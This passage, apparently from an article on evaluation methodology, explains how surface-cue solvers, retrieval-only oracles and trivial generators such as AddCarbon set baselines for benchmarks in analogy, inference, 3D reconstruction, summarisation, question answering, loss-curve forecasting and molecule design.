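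A program with less help from its designers makes a better baseline. *Modeling Gestalt Visual Reasoning on Raven’s Progressive Matrices* used an off-the-shelf model, trained on photographs of objects, that fills in missing parts of pictures. The model scored 27 out of 36 on the Colored Progressive Matrices, an easier version of the test for children. Many of those problems show a continuous pattern with a piece cut out, and a solver can often answer them by making the picture look complete. A score of 27 on this version is therefore poor evidence that a machine can find rules. People also complete the picture this way, and the paper treats this as an important part of how they take the test.

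### Same or different

Animal researchers have also had to distinguish following a rule from responding to a visual impression. Michael Young, Edward Wasserman and Joël Fagot studied how pigeons and baboons judge displays of small pictures. In the basic task, the animal sees 16 pictures and makes one response if they are all the same and another if they are all different. Both species learned this and did better than chance with pictures they had never seen, which looks like a grasp of sameness.

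The animals could also have been responding to how varied the display looked. The researchers measured variety by *entropy*:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the display that picture *i* takes up. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0 and sixteen different ones have an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4. Two different pictures have an entropy of only 1, which is closer to the "same" displays than to the "different" ones. An animal that understood the rule would still call them different, while an animal that judged variety would tend to call them the same.

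With fewer pictures in each display, pigeons and baboons increasingly responded "same" even when every picture was different. Their high scores with 16 pictures therefore did not prove that they had learned a rule about sameness. Judging variety is still a real ability, and some people respond to these displays in the same graded way.

### Word analogies

Many language programs represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that simple arithmetic on these vectors could solve analogies. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program computes king − man + woman and finds the word with the nearest vector, "queen".

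In general, for "*a* is to *a\** as *b* is to what?", the program returns the word *x* that maximises

cos(x, a\* − a + b)

where cos, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures how closely their directions match. Researchers took success as a sign that the vectors store each relation as a consistent step, so that the step from man to woman is also the step from king to queen. A randomly chosen word is almost never right, so even a modest score looks impressive next to chance.

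Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, proposed tougher baselines. One ignores the example pair and returns the word closest to the third word. For "banana is to bananas as dog is to what?", it returns the word closest to "dog", which may well be "dogs". Another ignores only the first word and returns the word closest to the second and third together. Linzen tested them on a standard set of 14 kinds of analogy, using vectors learned from different amounts of surrounding text.

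| Words of context on each side | Full method | Ignoring *a* | Nearest neighbour of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

With five words of context, the nearest neighbour of *b* was the right answer for 70% of the plurals. Subtracting the step instead of adding it still got 45% right. A high score on plurals may therefore show only that singulars and plurals lie close together. The baselines did poorly on other relations, such as "bad" to "worst". The full method always beat them, so the example pair usually contributes something.

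Each set of vectors has its own floor, so the sets rank differently by skill score than by accuracy. With the better baseline as the floor, the skill scores are 0.47, 0.42 and 0.38 from top to bottom. The vectors with the lowest accuracy give the strongest evidence of consistent steps.

The usual version of the test also prevents the program from returning any of the three words in the question. When Linzen lifted this restriction, the program returned *b* 93% of the time, so king − man + woman would usually give "king". People also rule out the words in the question, but the restriction hides how small the step from *b* often is.

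Linzen also tested the analogies in reverse. A consistent step should work equally well backwards, but accuracy fell by 11 points on average. For common capitals, accuracy was 90% from city to country but only 53% from country to city. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared the arithmetic with people's judgements of how similar two relations are. The arithmetic fitted those judgements better for some kinds of relation than for others.

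### Shared words and entailment

In natural language inference, the simplest surface rule is that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this rule on the training set of MNLI (MultiNLI), the more varied successor to SNLI. They found 2,419 examples in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and the rule gives the correct label for about 89% of them.

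McCoy and colleagues built HANS to find out whether models had learned the rule. In its 30,000 sentence pairs, the rule always applies but is right only half the time. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule. Under the *subsequence* rule, a premise entails any unbroken string of its words, and under the *constituent* rule, it entails any complete phrase or clause within it. For each rule, the table shows a pair on which it fails, and the accuracy of two models on pairs where it gives the right answer and on pairs where it gives the wrong one. BERT was trained on MNLI. The GPT-4 results come from *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tested the model on a sample of HANS with instructions but no examples.

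| Rule | Pair on which it fails | BERT, rule right | BERT, rule wrong | GPT-4, rule right | GPT-4, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% | 97% | 100% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 99% | 4% | 96% | 74% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 98% | 16% | 97% | 80% |

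A program that only checked for shared words would score 100% on the half of HANS where that rule is right and 0% on the half where it is wrong. BERT came close to this, although it had scored 84% on MNLI. Random guessing could also have produced its overall HANS accuracy of about 55%, but the split between the two halves suggests that it was following the rule. People recruited online scored 76% overall and did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so they were making a different kind of mistake.

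BERT scored nearly 100% on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to its training data, so its earlier low score does not prove that it could not learn the difference between "the doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor". However, it may partly have learned the sentence patterns. When they left some patterns out of training, BERT handled some of the omitted patterns well but scored 0% on others.

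*UNMASK* (2026) shows that an MNLI score is a poor measure of whether a model relies on matching words. BERT models trained in the usual way scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on the HANS pairs where shared words suggest the wrong answer. A training method designed to discourage shortcuts raised the score on those pairs to 54.3%, though it varied widely between training runs. The MNLI score barely changed (83.7%).

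Later language models do much better on HANS, but some still tend to follow the rule. GPT-4 got every misleading shared-word pair right, but on subsequence pairs it was 22 points less accurate when the rule was wrong than when it was right. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, one of the weaker models Yuan and colleagues tested, scored 99.7% on subsequence pairs when the rule was right and 6.0% when it was wrong. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI.

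Min and colleagues also tried adding a diagram of each sentence's meaning, made by another program, to the prompt. GPT-4o's score on HANS rose to 87%, but its score on MNLI fell to 75%. The gain on HANS had little to do with understanding. The diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, so the model answered "not entailed" more often. This helps on HANS, where the typical error is to answer "entailed" too often, but hurts elsewhere.

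Shuffling the words of both sentences also tests what word matching can achieve, since it keeps the overlap but removes who did what to whom. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this with four open models. The models kept 32% to 52% of their lead over chance on MNLI, but at most 27% on ANLI, whose writers composed hypotheses to fool strong models. A capable model might partly unscramble a short sentence, so the MNLI figure may not be entirely due to surface cues.

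In a related test they removed the nouns, and the models again kept more of their lead on MNLI. The models might have done this by memorising the test questions, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote new ones that no model could have seen. All eight language models kept more of their performance on new questions in MNLI's style than on new questions without its telltale cues. The researchers conclude that such results reveal more about the benchmark than about the model. A model that can answer correctly from scrambled sentences may still read intact ones properly.

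The strongest models also do worse without familiar words. In *Caliper* (2026), replacing the nouns lowered the scores of nine frontier models by an average of 30 points on CRASS, a test of what-if questions, and 18 points on e-CARE, a test of cause and effect. Some of this loss could be reasonable, since anyone asked what would happen if a glass fell on the floor needs to know that it is a glass.

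### Choosing hard questions with weak solvers

Benchmark makers can also run surface-similarity solvers before release and set aside the questions those solvers get right. The Allen Institute for AI did this for the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of 7,787 school science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC grids. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) describes the two solvers.

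The search solver joins the question to each answer option and searches for the combination in a large collection of web text. It picks the option whose best-matching sentence the search engine scores highest. For "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", it finds sentences such as "Air pressure is measured with a barometer" and picks "pressure".

The co-occurrence solver measures how strongly the words and phrases in the question are associated with those in each option. For two expressions *x* and *y*, it calculates *pointwise mutual information*:

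PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability of finding x and y within ten words of each other, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. The solver picks the option with the highest average. "Barometer" and "pressure" appear together unusually often, so the solver gets this question right as well.

Both solvers fail on "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The answer is luster, but the web text has no sentence saying that you can determine a mineral's luster by looking at it, and "mineral" is strongly associated with "hardness", one of the wrong options. Clark and colleagues put the 2,590 questions that both solvers got wrong into a Challenge Set and the other 5,197 into an Easy Set. The table gives scores on the test portion of each.

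| Solver | Easy Set | Challenge Set |
|---|---|---|
| Search (used as a filter) | 74.5% | 1.0% |
| Co-occurrence (used as a filter) | 77.8% | 2.0% |
| Search with a different text collection | 62.6% | 20.3% |
| BiDAF, a neural reading model | 50.1% | 26.5% |
| TableILP, which reasons over tables of facts | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The filters score about 50% and 53% on the two sets combined, so without the split, a system could have scored about 53% on a reasoning benchmark by counting which words appear together.

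The filters score almost zero on the Challenge Set because Clark and colleagues selected questions that both filters got wrong. The filters still got a few points for ties. The low scores alone don't show that the questions are hard, because filters that guessed at random would also score zero on questions selected this way. Hard questions that a filter happened to get right went into the Easy Set.

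The search solver with a different text collection is a fairer test. Its score drops from 62.6% on the Easy Set to 20.3% on the Challenge Set, so the Challenge questions are much harder for simple search. The drop for the neural models is less informative because nearly all of them start with a similar search for relevant sentences, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge. TableILP doesn't use that search, but its score on the Easy Set was already not far above guessing.

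The filtering also does not protect against other shortcuts. Language models later answered some of this benchmark's questions correctly from the options alone, a method neither filter used. Some of the questions that remain after filtering also require no reasoning. One Challenge question asks which element makes up most of the air we breathe, and anyone who remembers that it is nitrogen can answer it.

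Clark and colleagues released a separate collection of 14 million science sentences with the benchmark, and estimated that it mentions relevant knowledge for about 95% of the Challenge questions. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (2018), Boratko, Padigela and colleagues found that the collection often contains enough text to support the right answer, even though simple search returns irrelevant sentences. A better search engine could therefore raise a system's score on the Challenge Set without improving its reasoning.

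## Agents that can only retrieve existing answers

Suppose a retrieval-only agent has 1,000 finished 3D chair models and must supply a model of the chair in a photograph. It can return the one that looks most like the photograph, but it cannot alter that model or combine it with another. If the chair has three legs and none of the models does, the agent will get the number of legs wrong.

Call the collection D, the question *q* and the true answer *a*, and let s(d, a) be the score that an item *d* earns. A *practical* retrieval-only agent chooses an item using only the question:

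r(q) = some d in D

The *best-possible* retrieval-only agent sees the true answer and chooses the item that scores highest against it:

d\* = the d in D that maximises s(d, a)

Researchers in 3D vision call the second agent an oracle nearest neighbour, and chemists use a similar baseline called "best of dataset". The second agent can't be used to answer a new question because it needs the answer first.

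No agent limited to D can beat the best-possible one on any question, so copying from D cannot explain the score of a system with a higher average. A lower average doesn't show whether a system is copying, because it may be producing new answers that are not very good. The practical agent's score serves as the lower baseline.

### Rebuilding an object from one picture

In *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019) used both kinds of agent to examine the field of single-view 3D reconstruction, in which a program receives one picture of an object and has to produce its full shape, including the back. Neural networks for this task were supposed to work out the shape from cues such as shading, texture and perspective. The researchers suspected that the networks mostly recognised the object and produced a typical shape for it.

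The shapes came from ShapeNet, a large collection of computer models of objects. Many earlier studies had used only its 13 largest classes, but this one used all 55. In each class, 70% of the shapes went into the training set, 10% into the validation set and 20% into the test set, at random. Each shape was a grid of 128 × 128 × 128 cells, each full or empty, and the score was *intersection over union* (IoU):

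IoU = (cells full in both shapes) / (cells full in at least one)

Two shapes of 1,000 cells each that share 600 cells have an IoU of 600 / 1,400 = 0.43.

The study compared three leading networks, AtlasNet, OGN and Matryoshka Networks, with three baselines:

- *Clustering* sorts the training shapes into 500 groups and averages each group. An image classifier picks a group for the picture, and the baseline returns that group's average shape.
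- *Retrieval* uses a network that learns to match pictures with similar training shapes, and returns the closest one.
- *Oracle nearest neighbour* returns the training shape with the highest IoU against the true shape.

Clustering is retrieval-only if D is the set of 500 averages, which it computes before the test.

Among the methods without access to the answer, retrieval had the highest mean and median IoU and came first in 30 of the 55 classes. Clustering beat AtlasNet and OGN. The oracle's mean IoU was well above that of any other method. On one motorcycle, for example, the three networks scored between 0.38 and 0.47, clustering 0.46 and retrieval 0.57, while the nearest training shape scored 0.76. None of the practical methods did very well. Half of the retrieval baseline's answers had an IoU below 0.43.

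A network and a retrieval method could have similar average scores even if the network did well on unusual chairs and badly on ordinary ones, while retrieval did the reverse. Tatarchenko and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of scores within each class using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The distributions for the networks and the two practical baselines did not differ significantly in the vast majority of classes, but the oracle's distribution did differ in most classes.

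This is weaker evidence of sameness than it sounds, because the test seems to have treated every class as 50 observations, however many shapes it contained. The researchers ran the test on histograms with 50 bins, and their published p-values match those for two samples of 50. With samples that small, the test detects a difference only if the two distributions differ by about 28 percentage points somewhere.

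Tatarchenko and colleagues conclude that the networks mainly do recognition. Their scores support the weaker claim that this benchmark could not distinguish a network that reconstructs shapes from an agent that looks them up. Telling the two apart requires changing the test conditions, as with Clever Hans and the schoolchild.

### A different frame and a stricter score

In the usual setup, every car in the answers faces the same way, whatever angle the picture was taken from. A program that recognises a car can therefore get much of the shape right without working out where the camera was. In a *viewer-centred* frame, the answer has to face the way the object does in the picture. When Tatarchenko and colleagues switched to this frame, the scores for OGN and Matryoshka Networks fell a little, and the score for retrieval fell more.

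That suggests the networks were doing something besides looking up whole shapes. But the new frame also made retrieval harder to train. The five views of each training object now counted as five different shapes, so the retrieval network had less capacity for each.

The researchers also objected to IoU. Most of a solid object's cells are in its interior, so two shapes can overlap a good deal while their surfaces look quite different. They recommended an F-score computed from points on the surfaces. Precision is the share of predicted points that lie within a small distance of the true surface, and recall is the share of true points within that distance of the predicted surface. The table gives F-scores for five classes in the viewer-centred frame, with the distance set at 1% of the grid's width.

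| Class | AtlasNet | OGN | Matryoshka | Retrieval | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Guitar | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Car | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Chair | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Cabinet | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Retrieval is no longer the clear winner, and Matryoshka Networks even beat the oracle on chairs and cabinets. Copying might still explain those two scores. The oracle picked its training shapes by IoU, so it gives an upper limit on retrieval for IoU but not for F-score. Another training chair might have had an F-score above 0.27.

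### Recombining parts

Two members of the same team later tried to build a network that could reconstruct objects that retrieval cannot. In *Fostering Generalization in Single-view 3D Reconstruction*, Bechtold, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2021) supplied a depth map, which records the distance to every visible point and should make the front of the object almost trivial to reconstruct. But when they trained a standard network, ONet, on single chairs and showed it two chairs side by side, it produced a blob that matched neither.

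ONet had learned whole shapes, but none with two chairs together. Storing every pair would be impractical, because a collection of 1,000 chairs would need about half a million more items, even before allowing for different positions.

Their alternative, HPN, includes networks that each process only a small square of the depth map and reconstruct the matching piece of the shape. It joins the overlapping pieces and averages the result with the output of a network that processes the whole picture. The table shows F-scores after training on airplanes, cars and chairs. LDIF was the best earlier method, and the HPN figures are for the stronger of HPN's two versions.

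| Method | Classes seen in training | New classes | Two objects together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONet | 44.4% | 29.3% | 18.3% |
| LDIF | 76.7% | 32.1% | 16.4% |
| HPN | 54.9% | 48.2% | 42.4% |

LDIF would rank first by 22 points on a benchmark limited to the training classes, although it does worst of the three on pairs of objects.

Bechtold and colleagues then replaced the small networks with plain lookup. For each patch of the test picture, they found the most similar patch in the training set and pasted in the matching piece of 3D shape. The resulting shapes were roughly right but bumpy, and the search took three hours per shape instead of four seconds. They conclude that the ability to recombine parts matters more than the choice of network. They showed the lookup results in a few example pictures but did not score them.

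An agent that pastes patches together is no longer retrieval-only with respect to the training shapes. It would count as retrieval-only if the collection D contained every possible arrangement of patches, but D would then be extremely large and include many shapes that nobody had ever made.

### Summaries copied from the article

Text summarisation researchers have long reported two copying baselines together, one practical and one best-possible. Both return an *extract*, which is a summary made of whole sentences from the article. The practical baseline, *Lead-3*, returns the first three sentences. The best-possible baseline, the *best-extract oracle*, picks the sentences that best match a human-written summary. These baselines are retrieval-only if D is the set of all possible extracts, but not if D is the set of single sentences, because an extract joins several sentences.

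ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, counts words shared with a human summary. ROUGE-1 is the F1 for single words. *Get To The Point* (2017) describes a network that could write its own sentences as well as copy words from the article. On news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, it scored 39.53 on ROUGE-1, below the 40.34 of Lead-3, which copies the article's first three sentences.

*Get To The Point* offers two explanations. Journalists put the most important facts first, which helps Lead-3. ROUGE also rewards the article's own wording. For a story about people smugglers, the summary "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be good but score zero, because it shares no words with the reference. The paper's network copied whole sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human summaries.

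Later models did better. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores from *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (2019) for the same news stories and for XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

| Dataset | Opening sentences | Best-extract oracle | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 40.42 | 52.59 | 43.85 |
| XSum | 16.30 | 29.79 | 38.81 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, the best model closes only 28% of the ROUGE gap between Lead-3 and the oracle. The model is extractive, so its gain comes from choosing sentences better. This small gain may understate its usefulness. When people answered questions about 20 articles after reading only the summaries, they scored 58.9% with extracts from a model of this type and 42.5% with the opening sentences.

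On XSum, the best model beats the oracle by 9 points, so copying a sentence from the article cannot explain its score. The comparison does not rule out copying from elsewhere, such as the 204,045 summaries in the training set.

The oracle can also show how well copying could score on a dataset before anyone trains a model. *What is this Article about?* (2019), which describes XSum, reports the oracle's ROUGE-1 for several news collections. It was 89.63 on the part of the Newsroom collection whose summaries borrow most from the articles, and 29.85 on the part whose summaries borrow least. A summariser could therefore score very well on the first part just by copying from the articles.

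These oracles only approximate the best possible extractive score. *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization* (2018) points out that its oracle finds only an approximate maximum because it builds the extract greedily instead of trying every combination. The CNN/Daily Mail oracle in the table also chose sentences greedily, using ROUGE-2 rather than the ROUGE-1 shown in the table, so an extractive system could in principle score slightly above it.

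### Test questions that repeat training questions

Copying works even better when the test contains reworded training questions. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) looked for these in three popular sets of factual questions. For example, Natural Questions, which consists of search engine queries, has a test question asking who *plays* Max's voice in *A Goofy Movie* and a training question asking who *does* Max's voice.

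To measure the overlap, three annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each dataset against training questions with similar answers. Between 27.5% and 33.6% had a paraphrase in the training set. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. Between 57.9% and 71.7% of the test questions had an answer that appeared somewhere in the training set, perhaps as the answer to a different question.

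Lewis and colleagues then built practical retrieval-only agents that find the most similar training question and return its answer. The table compares the better agent with three trained models on Natural Questions. BART and T5 answered without retrieving any text, while FiD first retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages.

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
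|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-only | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| BART | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| T5 (11 billion parameters) | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| FiD | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |

BART's total score was no better than the retrieval-only agent's, and BART answered almost no questions correctly when the answer was new. FiD did slightly better than the retrieval-only agent on repeated questions and far better on all other questions.

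If D is the set of all training answers, the best possible agent limited to D gets a question right whenever its answer is in D, so its score on Natural Questions is the answer overlap, 63.6%. FiD scored lower overall, at 51.4%, but it got 34.5% of the questions whose answers are not in D right, and the agent limited to D gets none of them. The totals alone don't show that FiD did more than reuse training answers, so splitting the test by whether the answer is in D is more informative than comparing totals. The split is not perfectly fair, since common answers such as countries and small numbers are more likely to be in D, and the remaining questions may be harder.

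Whether FiD's success on new answers goes beyond retrieval also depends on what counts as the collection. Another model in the study got 19.3% of the same questions right by copying short spans of text from Wikipedia. An agent that could only retrieve training answers could not have done this, but if D is the set of all short spans in Wikipedia, the model is a retrieval-only agent.

### Copying what happened in similar training runs

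Training a large model is expensive, so researchers watch how its error (the *loss*) falls and stop runs that look unpromising. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether language models can predict the rest of a loss curve from its first 20%. One of its several baselines is a forecast that repeats the last observed value, which serves as the floor for the skill score.

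One experiment used a database of 1,726 past runs to find the three whose settings were most similar to those of a new run. The simplest baseline averages the later changes in those three runs and adds the average to the new run's last value. If the loss later fell by 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 in the three runs, the baseline predicts a fall of 1.0. A strictly retrieval-only baseline would return one old curve unchanged, whereas this one averages three curves and shifts the result.

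Zhao and colleagues compared this baseline with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol and with FT-PFN, a network built to extrapolate training curves. The table gives skill for the 123 runs together and separately for pretraining (the first, general stage of training) and fine-tuning (later training on narrower data).

| Forecaster | All runs | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the change in three similar runs | 0.597 | 0.722 | 0.297 |
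| GPT-5.6 Sol without the similar runs | 0.670 | 0.666 | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with them | 0.799 | 0.850 | 0.686 |
| FT-PFN without them | 0.623 | 0.625 | 0.620 |
| FT-PFN with them | 0.820 | 0.780 | 0.867 |

Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the similar runs raises its skill from 0.670 to 0.799, which reduces its error by 39%. Almost all of the gain is on pretraining.

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.799, while the copying baseline scores 0.597, with twice the error. Both use the same three runs, so the difference between them reflects what the model does beyond copying. Without this baseline, a reader might have credited the whole 0.799 to the model's understanding of training.

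FT-PFN, which scores 0.820, tests whether the task needs a language model. It gets the same three runs and numerical settings as GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol also gets a description of the experiment and some of its code. The overall difference between the two is small enough to be chance. On fine-tuning, though, the similar runs raise FT-PFN's score from 0.620 to 0.867 and barely improve GPT-5.6 Sol's. Those runs evidently contained useful information about fine-tuning that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor the copier used.

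### How much the best-possible agent learns from the answer

It may seem odd to call an agent simple when it has seen the true answer. But the best-possible agent can use the answer only to choose an item, and a choice among N items can pass on at most log₂ N bits of information:

information about the answer ≤ log₂ N

Choosing one of 500 average shapes gives at most 9 bits of information, equivalent to 9 yes-or-no answers, and choosing one of 100,000 shapes gives at most 17. Seventeen bits cannot specify the roughly 2.1 million cells of a 3D shape in Tatarchenko and colleagues' study. So when the oracle returns a shape that closely matches the true one, most of the match comes from what was already in the collection. This supports Tatarchenko and colleagues' complaint that ShapeNet's test shapes are too similar to its training shapes.

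The same reasoning fails when answers are short. On a multiple-choice test, suppose D contains only the answer letters A, B, C and D. The best-possible agent then needs only 2 bits per question to score 100% on any such test, however hard, so its score is uninformative.

Larger collections can have the same effect on longer answers. If a test has 100 true-or-false questions and each item in D is a complete answer sheet filled in by coin flips, the best-possible agent picks the sheet with the most correct answers.

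| Answer sheets in D | Bits available | Average score of the best sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 6.6 | about 62.5% |
| 1 million | 19.9 | about 74% |
| Every possible sheet (2¹⁰⁰) | 100 | 100% |

The second row is the maximum random baseline for 100 attempts. No sheet reflects any knowledge of the subject, yet the score rises to 100% as the collection grows. The oracle would also be perfect at reconstruction if the collection held every possible 3D grid, or at summarising if it held every possible text up to a given length. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies.

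Claims that retrieval could solve a benchmark, or that a system does more than retrieve, therefore have no definite meaning until someone says what D contains and how large it is. Researchers also need to choose D without using the test answers, since adding those answers would make any benchmark solvable by retrieval.

Even modest changes to D can change the score. *HiStruct+* (2022), a summarisation study, reports that the best-extract oracle had a ROUGE-1 of 52.46 on CNN/Daily Mail when it could use only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each article. On the same articles with 1,024 tokens, it scored 55.45. That 3-point difference is nearly as large as the best 2019 model's lead over Lead-3.

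In the training-curve study, three runs retrieved from the full database of 1,726 cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%. Three runs retrieved from a database of only 17 cut it by about 10%, which could have been chance. The researchers normally excluded runs from the same *sweep* as the test run, meaning a batch that someone launches together with slightly different settings. When they allowed such runs on one project's fine-tuning questions, the model's average error fell from 0.027 to 0.0021, so access to near-copies of the test run made it look about 13 times as accurate. When a language model's training data are unknown, nobody can check whether they included such near-copies.

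## Trivial generators of molecules and images

Unlike a 3D reconstruction or a summary, a generated molecule or picture of a dog has no reference answer to compare it with, so researchers usually check its quality and novelty instead. An output has *quality* if it is a good example of its kind, such as a molecule that could exist, and *novelty* if it was not in the training data.

It is easy to pass a quality check or a novelty check alone. Copies of training items have perfect quality but no novelty, and random combinations of atoms are nearly always new but nearly always impossible. Reporting a separate average for each check doesn't solve the problem, because a generator that returns 500 training molecules and 500 new but impossible ones would score 50% on both, even though none of its molecules passes both. Counting only the outputs that pass both would give this generator zero, but a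 program that makes a tiny change to each training item can still pass both every time.

### One extra carbon atom

Brown, Fiscato and colleagues (2018), in *GuacaMol*, introduced a benchmark for programs that design drug-like molecules. The training set comes from ChEMBL, a database of molecules that chemists have made and tested. In one part of the benchmark, a program has to generate thousands of molecules that resemble the training set, and it receives five scores between 0 and 1:

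- *validity*, the share of outputs that chemistry software accepts as possible molecules
- *uniqueness*, the share left after removing repeats
- *novelty*, the share that are not in the training set
- *KL divergence*, which compares the spread of properties such as molecular weight with that of the training set
- *Fréchet ChemNet Distance* (FCD), which makes a similar comparison using the internal numbers of a neural network trained to predict biological activity.

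Brown and colleagues included a dummy baseline that returns training molecules at random. It scored 1.000 for validity and 0.000 for novelty. It also had the highest scores of any system for KL divergence (0.998) and FCD (0.929). Brown and colleagues use these two scores as a guide to what a good generator can reach. The FCD score is below 1 because two random samples from the same database always differ a little.

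A baseline called AddCarbon fixes the random sampler's only bad score. It comes from *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019) by Renz and colleagues, and the scores below are those given in a summary of that paper, *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*. AddCarbon works on SMILES strings, which describe molecules as lines of text:

1. Pick a training molecule at random, say paracetamol, which is CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1.
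2. Insert a C at a random position. At the start, this gives CCC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1.
3. If the result is impossible or already in the training set, try again.
4. Otherwise, return it.

GuacaMol's novelty test converts each output to a canonical SMILES string, a standard spelling for that molecule, and checks whether the training set contains exactly the same string. The extra carbon changes the string, so the test finds no match. The test does not measure how different two molecules are, so it treats paracetamol with one more carbon as just as novel as a molecule unlike any in the training set.

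| Generator | Validity | Uniqueness | Novelty | KL divergence | FCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampler | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| AddCarbon | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.871 |
| LSTM network | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.991 | 0.913 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.870 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.863 |
| Graph MCTS (tree search) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.522 | 0.015 |

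AddCarbon's validity and novelty are perfect because step 3 discards every molecule that is invalid or already in the training set. Its KL divergence and FCD scores are high because adding one carbon barely changes the properties of a typical drug molecule. AddCarbon equals or beats the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild molecules, on all five measures. Only the LSTM clearly does better on KL divergence and FCD, and about 9% of its molecules were copies from the training set.

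AddCarbon alters the molecules it retrieves, so it is not a retrieval-only agent, but it alters them blindly. Medicinal chemists also sometimes add a carbon to a drug, but they choose the position for a reason and then test the result.

Renz and colleagues recommend measuring the probability that a model gives to real molecules it has not seen. AddCarbon would score very poorly on this test, since it gives zero probability to anything other than a training molecule with one carbon added. The test works only for models that can report these probabilities, and many generators can't.

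Some novelty tests are even easier to pass than GuacaMol's. *Llamol*, which describes a language model that generates molecules, compares SMILES strings as plain text and warns that this misses alternative spellings. Ethanol can be written CCO or OCC, so a program could pass such a test by copying a molecule and spelling it differently.

Papers on molecule generators now routinely check exact-match novelty, and some go further. *Beyond Flat Walks* (2026) includes a column for training molecules in its GuacaMol results, with the same validity (1.000) and novelty (0.000) as in 2018, and a separate table for novel molecules only. Neither step would detect AddCarbon, which has no column in the results. The paper's five generators have raw FCDs between 0.871 and 1.799, where lower is better. GuacaMol's score is exp(−0.2 × FCD), so AddCarbon's score of 0.871 corresponds to a raw FCD of about 0.69.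 If both papers calculated FCD the same way, AddCarbon would have a better FCD than all five generators.

FCD also remains a main measure. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Molecular Grammars for Generative and Foundation Models in Chemistry*, report that their method ranks first in FCD on five benchmarks. They note that modern generators already come close to reference levels on two older benchmarks, and they built a harder one with more varied ring structures.

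### The best molecule already in the database

In the other part of GuacaMol, a program has to find molecules that score well on each of 20 goals. One goal is to rediscover the painkiller celecoxib, and another is to find molecules that resemble both camphor and menthol. The program can submit molecules for scoring and improve its guesses, but it has no access to the scoring method.

The dummy baseline is "best of dataset", which scores every training molecule and returns the best. Chemists call this virtual screening. It is the best possible retrieval-only agent, and unlike the oracle in 3D vision, it is also a practical method, because every program can use the scoring function. The table gives each system's total and its skill score, with best of dataset as the floor and 20 as a perfect score.

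| System | Total out of 20 | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Graph GA | 17.983 | 0.74 |
| LSTM network | 17.340 | 0.66 |
| SMILES GA | 14.396 | 0.29 |
| Best of dataset | 12.144 | 0 |
| Graph MCTS | 9.009 | −0.40 |

The two GAs are genetic algorithms, which repeatedly mutate molecules and keep the better ones. Both start from the highest-scoring molecules in the training set, which are what the dummy returns, so only the improvement over those molecules comes from the search. Graph MCTS starts from two carbon atoms. Its negative skill means that a chemist would do better to search the database, though it may still be able to design molecules.

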